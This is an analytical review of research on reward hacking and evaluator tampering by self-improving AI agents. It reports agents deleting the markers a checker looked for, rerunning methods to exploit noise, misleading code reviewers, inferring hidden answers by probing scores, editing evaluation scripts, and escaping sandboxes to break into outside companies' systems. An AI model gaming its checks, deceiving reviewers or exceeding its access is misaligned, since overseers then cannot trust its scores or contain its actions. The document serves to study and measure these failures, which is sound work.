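Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to fix this. They tested each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks and scored it from 0 to 2 on each. An agent earned one point if its log showed no invented results. It could then earn a second by using tools in every call to the model, which presumably kept agents from scoring well by never using tools at all. To catch invented results, the agent's code added special markers to the record of each real tool call, and a hidden checker searched the model's own text for those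 markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool record.

In 150 iterations the search found two promising agents. Node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the text if the tool had never run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues judge the score legitimate, although this remedy is close to a hack because it also deletes what the checker looks for. Node 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits without solving the problem. It got this score because its last edit removed the markers the checker looks for, which violated its instructions.

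The edit looked like routine tidying, and a comment in the new code described the change as using a structured format instead of text markers. A rule that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen node 114 over the agent that had made real progress.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the checking functions because hacking was more frequent when agents could see them, although they give no figures for this. Hiding the functions didn't prevent node 114's edit, because the markers were in code that the agent could change. The case shows that an agent can win such a search by tampering, but not how often agents tamper, because the researchers don't report how many others tried something similar.

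### An audit of published runs

Wang and colleagues looked for tampering in the published runs of five systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents, ADAS, AFlow and ScientistOne. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new agents, and AFlow searches for better workflows, which are sequences of model calls. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

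The audit treats all the edits in one iteration as a unit and labels each problem in two ways. The role is the step of the loop where the problem occurs: execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation. The obligation is the condition that no longer holds, and there are seven of them:

| Obligation | What must hold | Illustrative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the claim based on it | Presenting accuracy on easy tasks as overall accuracy |
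| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it stands for | Saving 1.0 in place of the computed score |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | Retrying failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
| Access boundaries | The agent reaches only what it may | Reading the held-out answers |
| Protected artefacts | Protected files keep their contents | Rewriting a test file |
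| Provenance | A result belongs to the version and run it names | Giving a new version its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Dropping crashed tasks from the average |

Real changes have no reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues first tested their auditors on planted edits. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inserted one to five pairs of edits into each recorded change in a set. Both edits in a pair are in the same place and seem to do the same job, but only one violates an obligation. The same model wrote both, so an auditor can't pick out the violation by recognising the model's style.

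The auditors then had to find the tampering lines in the whole change. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the benign edits. Gemini 3.7 Flash found only 24.8% but wrongly flagged just 0.2%. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the real runs. It found 74.9%, wrongly flagged 6.3%, and cost about 3% as much as Sol.

Luna reported tampering in every system:

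| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues took each system's top-ranked final agent, traced its ancestry back to the start, and counted the findings still active along that lineage. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations lasted to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Descendants inherit a flagged line until a later edit happens to remove it. AFlow's runs lasted at most 20 iterations, and several of its final agents had no findings.

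The persistence of the flagged edits doesn't show that they helped these agents win, because a harmless edit would survive in the same way. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of 1.18 findings per iteration, any lineage of three edits would have about 3.5 findings. To show that selection favours tampering, someone would have to compare the winning lineages with the losing ones.

The kind of tampering also differs between systems. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, while recording accounted for 30% in the Darwin Gödel Machine and execution for 42% in ADAS. The evaluator that guides the HyperAgents search is outside the editable program, so at least some of that system's evaluation findings probably concern scoring code that the agents wrote for their own use. A fault in that code could misdirect the next edit without changing which agents the search selects. Luna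 is also much less reliable at labelling tampering than at detecting it. It gave the correct role for 40.2% of the planted tampering edits, or roughly half of those it detected.

### How much of this could be false alarms?

A false-alarm rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to each edit, and an iteration can contain many. If an iteration contains ten benign edits and Luna errs on each independently, the chance of at least one false finding is

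1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 0.48

An iteration with 20 benign edits has a 73% chance of raising at least one false alarm. False alarms alone would produce the reported rate for AFlow if each iteration contained about 3 benign edits. The same is true at about 15 edits for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 20 for HyperAgents and 29 for ADAS. Wang and colleagues observe that real changes often span many edits across several files, but they give no average in the main text.

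Independent false alarms can't fully explain the ADAS result. If they were frequent enough to affect 84.6% of iterations, they would produce about 1.8 findings per iteration, but ADAS had only 1.12. An auditor that tends to report one problem per change, regardless of what the change contains, could explain it.

Luna also misses a quarter of the planted tampering, which pushes the other way. Let q be the share of edits that really tamper. The share that Luna flags is then

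flagged = 0.749 × q + 0.063 × (1 − q)

If the Darwin Gödel Machine makes 10 edits per iteration, its 1.18 findings per iteration are 11.8% of the edits, which gives a q of about 8%, or 0.8 real cases per iteration. If it makes 20 edits, Luna flags only 5.9% of them, which is below Luna's false-alarm rate and would be consistent with no tampering. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of edits per iteration, which is not in the main text.

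The planted benign edits may also have been unusually hard to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each one to closely match a tampering edit, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand to see whether its performance carried over to natural changes. They put the details in a supplement and don't report in the main text what share of the findings held up.

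That share would be the most useful figure. A second audit with a cautious model would also help. It would miss most tampering, but its findings would be hard to dismiss, because at Gemini 3.7 Flash's false-alarm rate, ten benign edits would produce a false finding only 2% of the time.

Even a correct finding of tampering may not be evidence of cheating, because the audit's definition ignores intent. A careless bug that drops crashed tasks counts the same as a deliberate one. A tampering rate of 63% therefore doesn't mean that agents tried to cheat in 63% of iterations. The definition is still sensible for deciding whether to trust a score. NIST, the US standards agency, took a similar position in 2025, arguing that a measurement loses validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's intent was.

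The audit could also miss cheating that leaves the harness unchanged. NIST's examples include agents that solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by searching the project's history for information about later versions of the code. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same benchmark.

### Automated researchers with a separate evaluator

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a much lower rate from an experiment at Anthropic. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents were improving other models, not themselves, but they worked in a similar loop: they proposed methods, received scores, and made new proposals based on the best results.

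Five agents worked in parallel on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read about earlier methods and results, described its own method in a short paper, and submitted the code. One monitor checked that the code used no benchmark data and no training data from stronger models. Another checked that the paper described the code accurately. The agent could train the target model only after both checks, for about 30 minutes on one processor.

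A separate evaluator loaded the trained model and returned the scores. It scored only code that the monitors had approved, and any change to the code required new approval. The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data.

A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method therefore had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

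The winning methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 96% for reward hacking, and amounts in between for the other eight problems. On all ten problems, the winning method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems that human researchers also tackled, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

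In a trial closer to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

To look for cheating, Chen and colleagues had a model read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and rate each part from 1 to 5 for suspicion. A 4 meant the agent had clearly worked towards a cheat in its reasoning or actions, even if the cheat failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record. This process identified 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

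The 39 cases fall into three overlapping groups. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

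The separate evaluator probably mattered more than the low rate of tampering. If tampering succeeds, a long search will usually select it even at a 2% rate. Chen and colleagues ran ten searches of about 160 methods each, with a slightly higher rate of attempted cheating, and a cheating method came close to winning in only one. They excluded the flagged methods, but this could have changed the winner in at most one search, because only one flagged method had ranked in the top three of its search.

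The study followed an April experiment in which Anthropic also used automated researchers. The company had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test labels from a remote service. The cheating monitor may have missed some cases, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

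### Why the rates are so far apart

The 63% for the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from an audit by Wang and colleagues, who counted iterations whose code violated an obligation, intentionally or not. The 2.4% in Anthropic's study is the share of attempts in which Chen and colleagues found an agent visibly reasoning or acting towards a cheat. The audit would therefore count an accidental bug in the scoring code, but Anthropic's study would not. An unchanged rerun would count only in Anthropic's study, because it leaves no edit for an auditor to find.

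Most of Anthropic's 39 cases are also not tampering in the strict sense. Rerunning a method exploits noise in the score, and copying a benchmark's format exploits the choice of test, but neither changes how the evaluator works. The 8 attempts to mislead the reviewer come closest to tampering, and they are only 0.5% of the total.

The agents had different opportunities to tamper, too. Anthropic's agents could not edit the scorer and knew that a monitor would read their code, whereas the audited systems let agents rewrite large parts of their own harness without needing a monitor to approve each change. The two studies also used different auditors, models and tasks, so dividing one rate by the other would not show how much a separate evaluator helps.

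*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gives a fairer comparison because it varies the agent's access while keeping the tasks and models the same. The agents had three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They could edit any file in a fresh workspace, including the evaluation script. In some conditions, a copy of the script outside the workspace computed the score, and in some the training code couldn't read the test data.

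Scripted attacks, which tried both to alter the evaluator and to read the test data, showed what each barrier does:

| Condition | Altering the score | Reading test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Outside scoring only | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Test data blocked only | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Both protections | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

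Atinafu and Cohen then ran ordinary agents told only to improve the metric. These agents edited the evaluator in half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data. Their edits changed the reported score when there was no outside scoring. Outside scoring prevented this in every case, but the median run took 25–31% longer.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The agents used two small, old models, one of them TinyLlama, and any patch to the evaluation script counted as an attempt. The rate was exactly 50% for both models, and the experiment used equal numbers of two types of agent, so one type may have edited the script every time and the other never. The effect of outside scoring is much more certain because it follows from the design. Editing the script can't change a score that another program computes.

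How often agents tamper with their evaluation depends at least as much on the task as on the model. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks without mentioning hacking. The models hacked the reward in 2.9% of runs when they had to build a specific piece of software, and in 30.5% when they had to carry out open-ended research and could shape the evidence for their own claims. On one task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. In runs where the researchers could date the start of the hacking, it typically began about 71% of the way through, often after the agent had come across something like exposed test labels, so a short trial would miss much of it.

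Planting shortcuts in the tasks raises the rate further. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks, and two AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Adding a validation rule to the basic prompt lowered the overall rate only modestly, from 60.2% to 54.0%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. These figures are useful for comparing agents and instructions, but they overstate how often hacking occurs in tasks without planted shortcuts.

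### An early count of unsafe edits

One of the first language-model systems to rewrite its own improvement code also provides one of the largest samples. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, called an improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a given piece of code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code.

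To measure how often a language model would remove a safety restriction, Zelikman and colleagues generated 10,000 independent edits of a starting program that contained a setting to keep code inside a sandbox. GPT-4 produced code that appeared to run outside the sandbox in 0.42% of edits, and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. A warning not to change the setting didn't reduce the rate. The model's comments typically gave efficiency as the reason. They detected these edits by searching for two pieces of text, so the count is approximate.

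Even at a rate of 0.42% per edit, a search of 200 independent edits has a 57% chance of including at least one that leaves the sandbox, though leaving a sandbox is not the same as altering a score.

In STOP, when Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, most programs obeyed them at first. The programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the improver selected them. In another case, the improved code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring formula reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. The same kind of error could have produced a plausible score, such as 95%, which would have been harder to notice.

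### Hacks that spread between agents

These rates are calculated as if each agent came up with hacks on its own. But in a self-improvement loop, agents often read code and notes left by earlier agents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hack can spread this way.

Hu and colleagues first trained small open models on programming problems with a test program that was easy to fool. One model learned to add a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed. Another learned to end the test program early with a success code. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed this test program and failed a stricter one.

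They then showed other models several of these submissions, presented as a teammate's, and gave them a different problem. After ten examples with the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked 84.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 could try again after failing, it produced at least one hack on 24.9% of the problems where its first attempt failed.

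Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, so that only the first agent saw the original hacks. On hard problems, the hack often survived after its source had gone. They derive a condition for whether it will spread. Let x be the share of hacks among the submissions that pass the weak test, k the number of examples each agent sees, θ the chance that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u its success rate when it sees none. While hacks are rare,

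next x ≈ R × x, where R = k × θ / u

If an agent sees k earlier passing submissions and a share x of them are hacks, the chance that it sees a hack is about k × x. If it copies a hack it sees with probability θ, it hacks with probability of about k × x × θ. Dividing by u, the share of submissions that pass, gives the share of hacks among the next passing submissions, so each step multiplies the share by R = k × θ / u. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25, and a 2% share grows to about 6% after five steps. If the problems are easier and u is 0.8, R is about 0.63, and the share falls to about 0.2% over the same five steps. The formula assumes that agents see random examples and never invent the hack themselves.

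This suggests that the risk may rise late in a search, when mostly hard tasks remain and honest solutions are scarce. The hacks can also become more persuasive. Along the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying ending the test early became more frequent and more convincing.

Hu and colleagues studied teams of coding agents, not a self-improvement loop, and they deliberately trained the first hackers to hack. But some of the channels are similar to those in a self-improvement loop. A HyperAgents meta-agent, for example, can read the archive of earlier programs. The experiments also included a step much like choosing a parent, in which a model assigned tasks to coders based partly on which tests they had passed before. Several models chose the hacking coder more often than a version of the same coder that was not trained to hack.

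Agents that reviewed their own code hacked less, though most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewing models blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the weak test.

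## Do the measured gains hold on tasks the system has not seen?

A self-improving agent can score much higher without altering its evaluator and still be no better at new tasks, because its changes may suit only the tests that guided the search. Several groups have checked for this by scoring the results on tests the search never used. Their findings conflict, partly because these tests range from harder checks of the same program to different benchmarks.

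### Public scores and private scores

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, ran one of the largest of these studies. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an agent optimised a public score for 100 steps per task while the researchers kept a private score that it never saw. The private tests put the finished code to more realistic use than the public tests did, so they were more than a second sample of the same questions.

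In the 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with the new kernel. On ten scheduling, packing and similar problems from ALE-Bench, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered the full set.

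The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it raised the public score but not the private one. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, across agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. On KernelBench, the gap between public and private success rates grew with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

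Some edits of this kind are plain exploits, such as switching off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs for training. But the definition can also catch honest work. If a kernel takes up a share s of the training time and becomes k times faster, the whole run speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a kernel takes 1% of the running time and becomes 1.5 times faster, the overall speedup is about 0.3%. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain, and the study would then record a real improvement as a hack. The 73.8% therefore measures how often the public score was misleading, and the agents probably cheated less often than that.

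When the agent was asked to check its own work for hacking after every rise in the public score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

The same group later built a benchmark around the idea. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is simply

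gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two rates was larger for weaker models and for longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

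In one case, an agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

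Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count every gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but some of these programs may just be badly designed, which would also explain why weaker models do worse. Making harder tests visible can help if the agent could do the work but had no reason to. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

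### Flaws in a scorer that nobody altered

Hidden tests can still miss a flaw in the scoring program. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders who ran the kernels could not reproduce some of these results. The search had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the required calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem. Measuring the same kernels with different code revealed the flaw, which testing on more kernel tasks might not have done.

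*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* records similar loopholes in work with AlphaEvolve, even though AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator. Some arose where a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at a finite number of points. As an illustration, suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it at every multiple of 1/1000. The function

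f(x) = −sin²(1000πx)

is zero at all of those points and negative everywhere else, so it passes. An evaluator that computes bounds for whole intervals would reject it. Mathematicians can also check a proposed answer with a separate proof. No such proof is available for the claim that one coding agent is better than another, so researchers have to rely on further tests.

### Evolved harnesses on new tasks

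The relevant test of a self-improving agent is whether its changes to itself help with tasks it has not seen. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies often failed to test this, because they used the same benchmark to search for a better harness and to report its score. The studies also didn't check whether the original agent would have done as well by trying each task several times on the same budget.

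The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, and allowed each method five rounds or attempts. The results are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without access to the tests, the original agent solved 68.2% of the tasks in a single attempt and 72.3% when it chose the best of five attempts itself, while the evolved harness solved 67.4%. When tests were used to select a successful attempt, repeated sampling solved 82.0% and harness evolution 79.0%.

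They then used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a harness and 34 for a final test. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. This is only weak evidence against a modest gain, because with 34 tasks run twice, the standard error of one model's score is about 6 points if the runs are independent.

Harness evolution did much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its whole harness and 43.3 with a fixed one, using the same number of actions. The agent revised its harness separately for each game while playing it. This adaptation is useful, but it doesn't show that the changes would help in a new game.

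Other studies did find gains on unseen tasks. Luo and colleagues tested HarnessBank on seven benchmarks, each with separate training and test tasks. On six, the evolved harness gained 9.2 to 15.4 points on the test tasks, and each gain was statistically significant. These included Terminal-Bench 2, where the score rose from 36.1% to 45.4%. On the seventh, SWE-bench, the harness gained 5.1 points on 26 tasks, which could easily be chance.

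Their data also show that the evolved agent's advantage over the original doesn't come only from having more attempts. When each agent had three attempts at the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, the evolved agent solved 58.3% at least once and the original solved 52.8%. But the original agent solved more tasks in three attempts than the evolved agent did in one, both there and on four other benchmarks. Someone who can easily recognise a correct answer may therefore do better by retrying than by evolving a harness. If answers are hard to check, the higher success rate on a single attempt matters more.

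*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes an experiment in which each model rewrote its own harness, starting from 49 lines of code and using tasks from five benchmarks at once. On unseen tasks from those benchmarks, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Luna had added code that deleted old messages when the conversation grew long, and in later rounds it made the code delete more and more. The agent lost track of what users had asked for and ran out of time.

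The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from the SWE-bench search also kept some of its gains when Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced its underlying model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Both tests still used the benchmark that had guided the search.

Testing each agent on the benchmark it was not evolved on is stricter. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. It achieved nearly 90% of the gain from evolving on Polyglot directly. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, and so achieved only about 15% of the gain from evolving on SWE-bench directly.

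*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that improves other programs. The agent sees a public score for each task, but the outer search uses private scores to choose between agents. In an eight-day run, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent beat the starting agent on four outside benchmarks, and it matched or beat a version that the company's engineers had developed over two years. One of the benchmarks, weather forecasting, was unlike anything in the search. Every agent had the same budget per task, so the improvement didn't come from a larger budget.

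### Why the results differ

The studies differ in which model wrote the edits and in how the search decided what to keep:

| Study | Model that edits | Model that does the tasks | Basis for keeping a change | Result on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Same as the agent's | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini | Best harness on 10 validation tasks | No average change |
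| Luo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.6-27B | Three runs per task and a significance test | Significant gains on six of seven benchmarks |
| Xu | Same as the agent's | Four GLM and GPT models | New version runs without crashing | From a gain of 5.3 points to a loss of 9.2 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini | Archive of all agents that can still edit code | Gains of 14.7 and 4.5 points on the other benchmark |
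| Srikanth and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Higher private score over several runs | Gains on all four benchmarks |

The largest gains seem to come from fixing an obvious weakness in the starting agent. Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the search, and its average score rose by 12.5 points. Nearly all of this gain came from a web-research benchmark, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting agent had often crashed on it because a single search printed more text than the model could read, and the evolved harness truncated long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

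HarnessBank's typical repair was similar. Qwen3.6-27B often used up its reasoning budget and returned nothing, so the evolved harness detected these empty turns and recovered from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. An agent without such weaknesses has less to gain.

This also helps explain why some changes transfer between models and others do not. A better file editor can help any model, but a fix for an error that one model tends to make may not help another. When Luo and colleagues applied one of HarnessBank's repairs for Qwen3.6-27B to a larger Qwen model, the larger model's score rose by only 0.2 points. On mathematics problems, adding a repair designed for Gemini to the larger model's harness lowered its score by 15.7 points.

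Wang, Zhu and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may not depend much on the harness, which would help explain their result. Xu's results count against this. On 29 unseen tasks from the same version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7% to an average of 84.7% over three separate searches. But Xu's starting harness had no time limit on commands and no protection against long outputs, so there may have been more to fix.

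The size of the search probably matters too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues' search had at most 225 training runs, from 45 tasks run once in each of five rounds. The HarnessBank comparison used between 780 and 2,310 runs per method, and repeated runs made lucky changes easier to reject. HarnessBank also used a strong model to repair the harness of a much smaller one. In the same comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine apparently had the small model write its own edits, and it did worse, with a significant gain on only one of five benchmarks. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

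### A near-perfect result that partly transferred

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated researchers shows how a very high score can shrink in new settings. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

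The best accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best accuracy is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 scores 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences. The work took five days (800 agent-hours in total) and cost about $18,000. Two people had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods.

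The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction and watching the score, since a rise meant the new answer was correct. Capping submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but a result chosen after unlimited feedback is still likely to look somewhat better than it is.

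The team then tried the best method on other datasets, allowing changes only to its settings. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was a large drop, though still double the human baseline. A second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there.

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was one that had scored 0.78 on chat. Nobody has therefore shown that the 0.97 method fails at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not get good enough initial judgements from the model.

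As a remedy, Anthropic proposed letting agents test against several datasets during the search. The August follow-up did this for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and its winning methods held up on unseen benchmarks. But it tackled different problems, so the broader tests may not be the only reason for the better transfer.

### What the score leaves out

New tasks of the same kind can confirm that an agent is better at what the score measures, but they can't reveal changes in anything else. Zhao and colleagues give an example from ordinary testing. Claude Opus 4.6, working under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler and developed it against a respected suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed them all, but every program in the suite was valid, and a compiler also has to reject invalid ones. It made many errors of this kind, such as accepting a program that passed three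 numbers to a function that takes two. A larger suite of valid programs would not have exposed these errors.

Unmeasured behaviour can also improve. Srikanth and colleagues found that reward hacking on kernel tasks, which were not part of the search, fell from 55% to 32% as AIDE² evolved, compared with 39% for the agent built by engineers. The search did not measure hacking directly, but it chose agents by private scores, so an agent that tailored its solutions to the public tests would usually have lost. That may explain the improvement.

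Nothing comparable protects behaviour that doesn't affect the score. Anthropic acknowledges that its August experiment could have missed damage to abilities it didn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that causes unintended harm. In one of the paper's tests, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it began using a memory of its own past work.

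## Does an outside evaluator stay out of reach as systems grow more capable?

An outside evaluator protects a self-improvement loop only while the system can't influence the evaluator. A more capable system might get past the barriers around the evaluator and reach the scoring program or the answers. Without tampering with the evaluator, it might also learn to work out what is rewarded and aim for that, even where the designers want something else. An attacker might also corrupt the tests, so that an evaluator working as designed selects worse agents. The best evidence on the barriers comes from cybersecurity tests at AI companies, not from self-improvement loops.

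### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran in a sandbox meant to keep them off the public internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software the sandbox relied on. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

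The models were trying to pass the test. OpenAI explained in its first disclosure that they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Atinafu and Cohen's experiments showed that outside scoring alone does not protect a test's answers.

OpenAI had some warning, because agents had already compromised the same software in late June through a different flaw. An alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but those on call judged that it could continue. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents began exploiting the new flaw the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

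The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment.

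The misconfiguration doesn't explain why Claude went on to attack real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and eventually got into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record with clearer evidence, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness.

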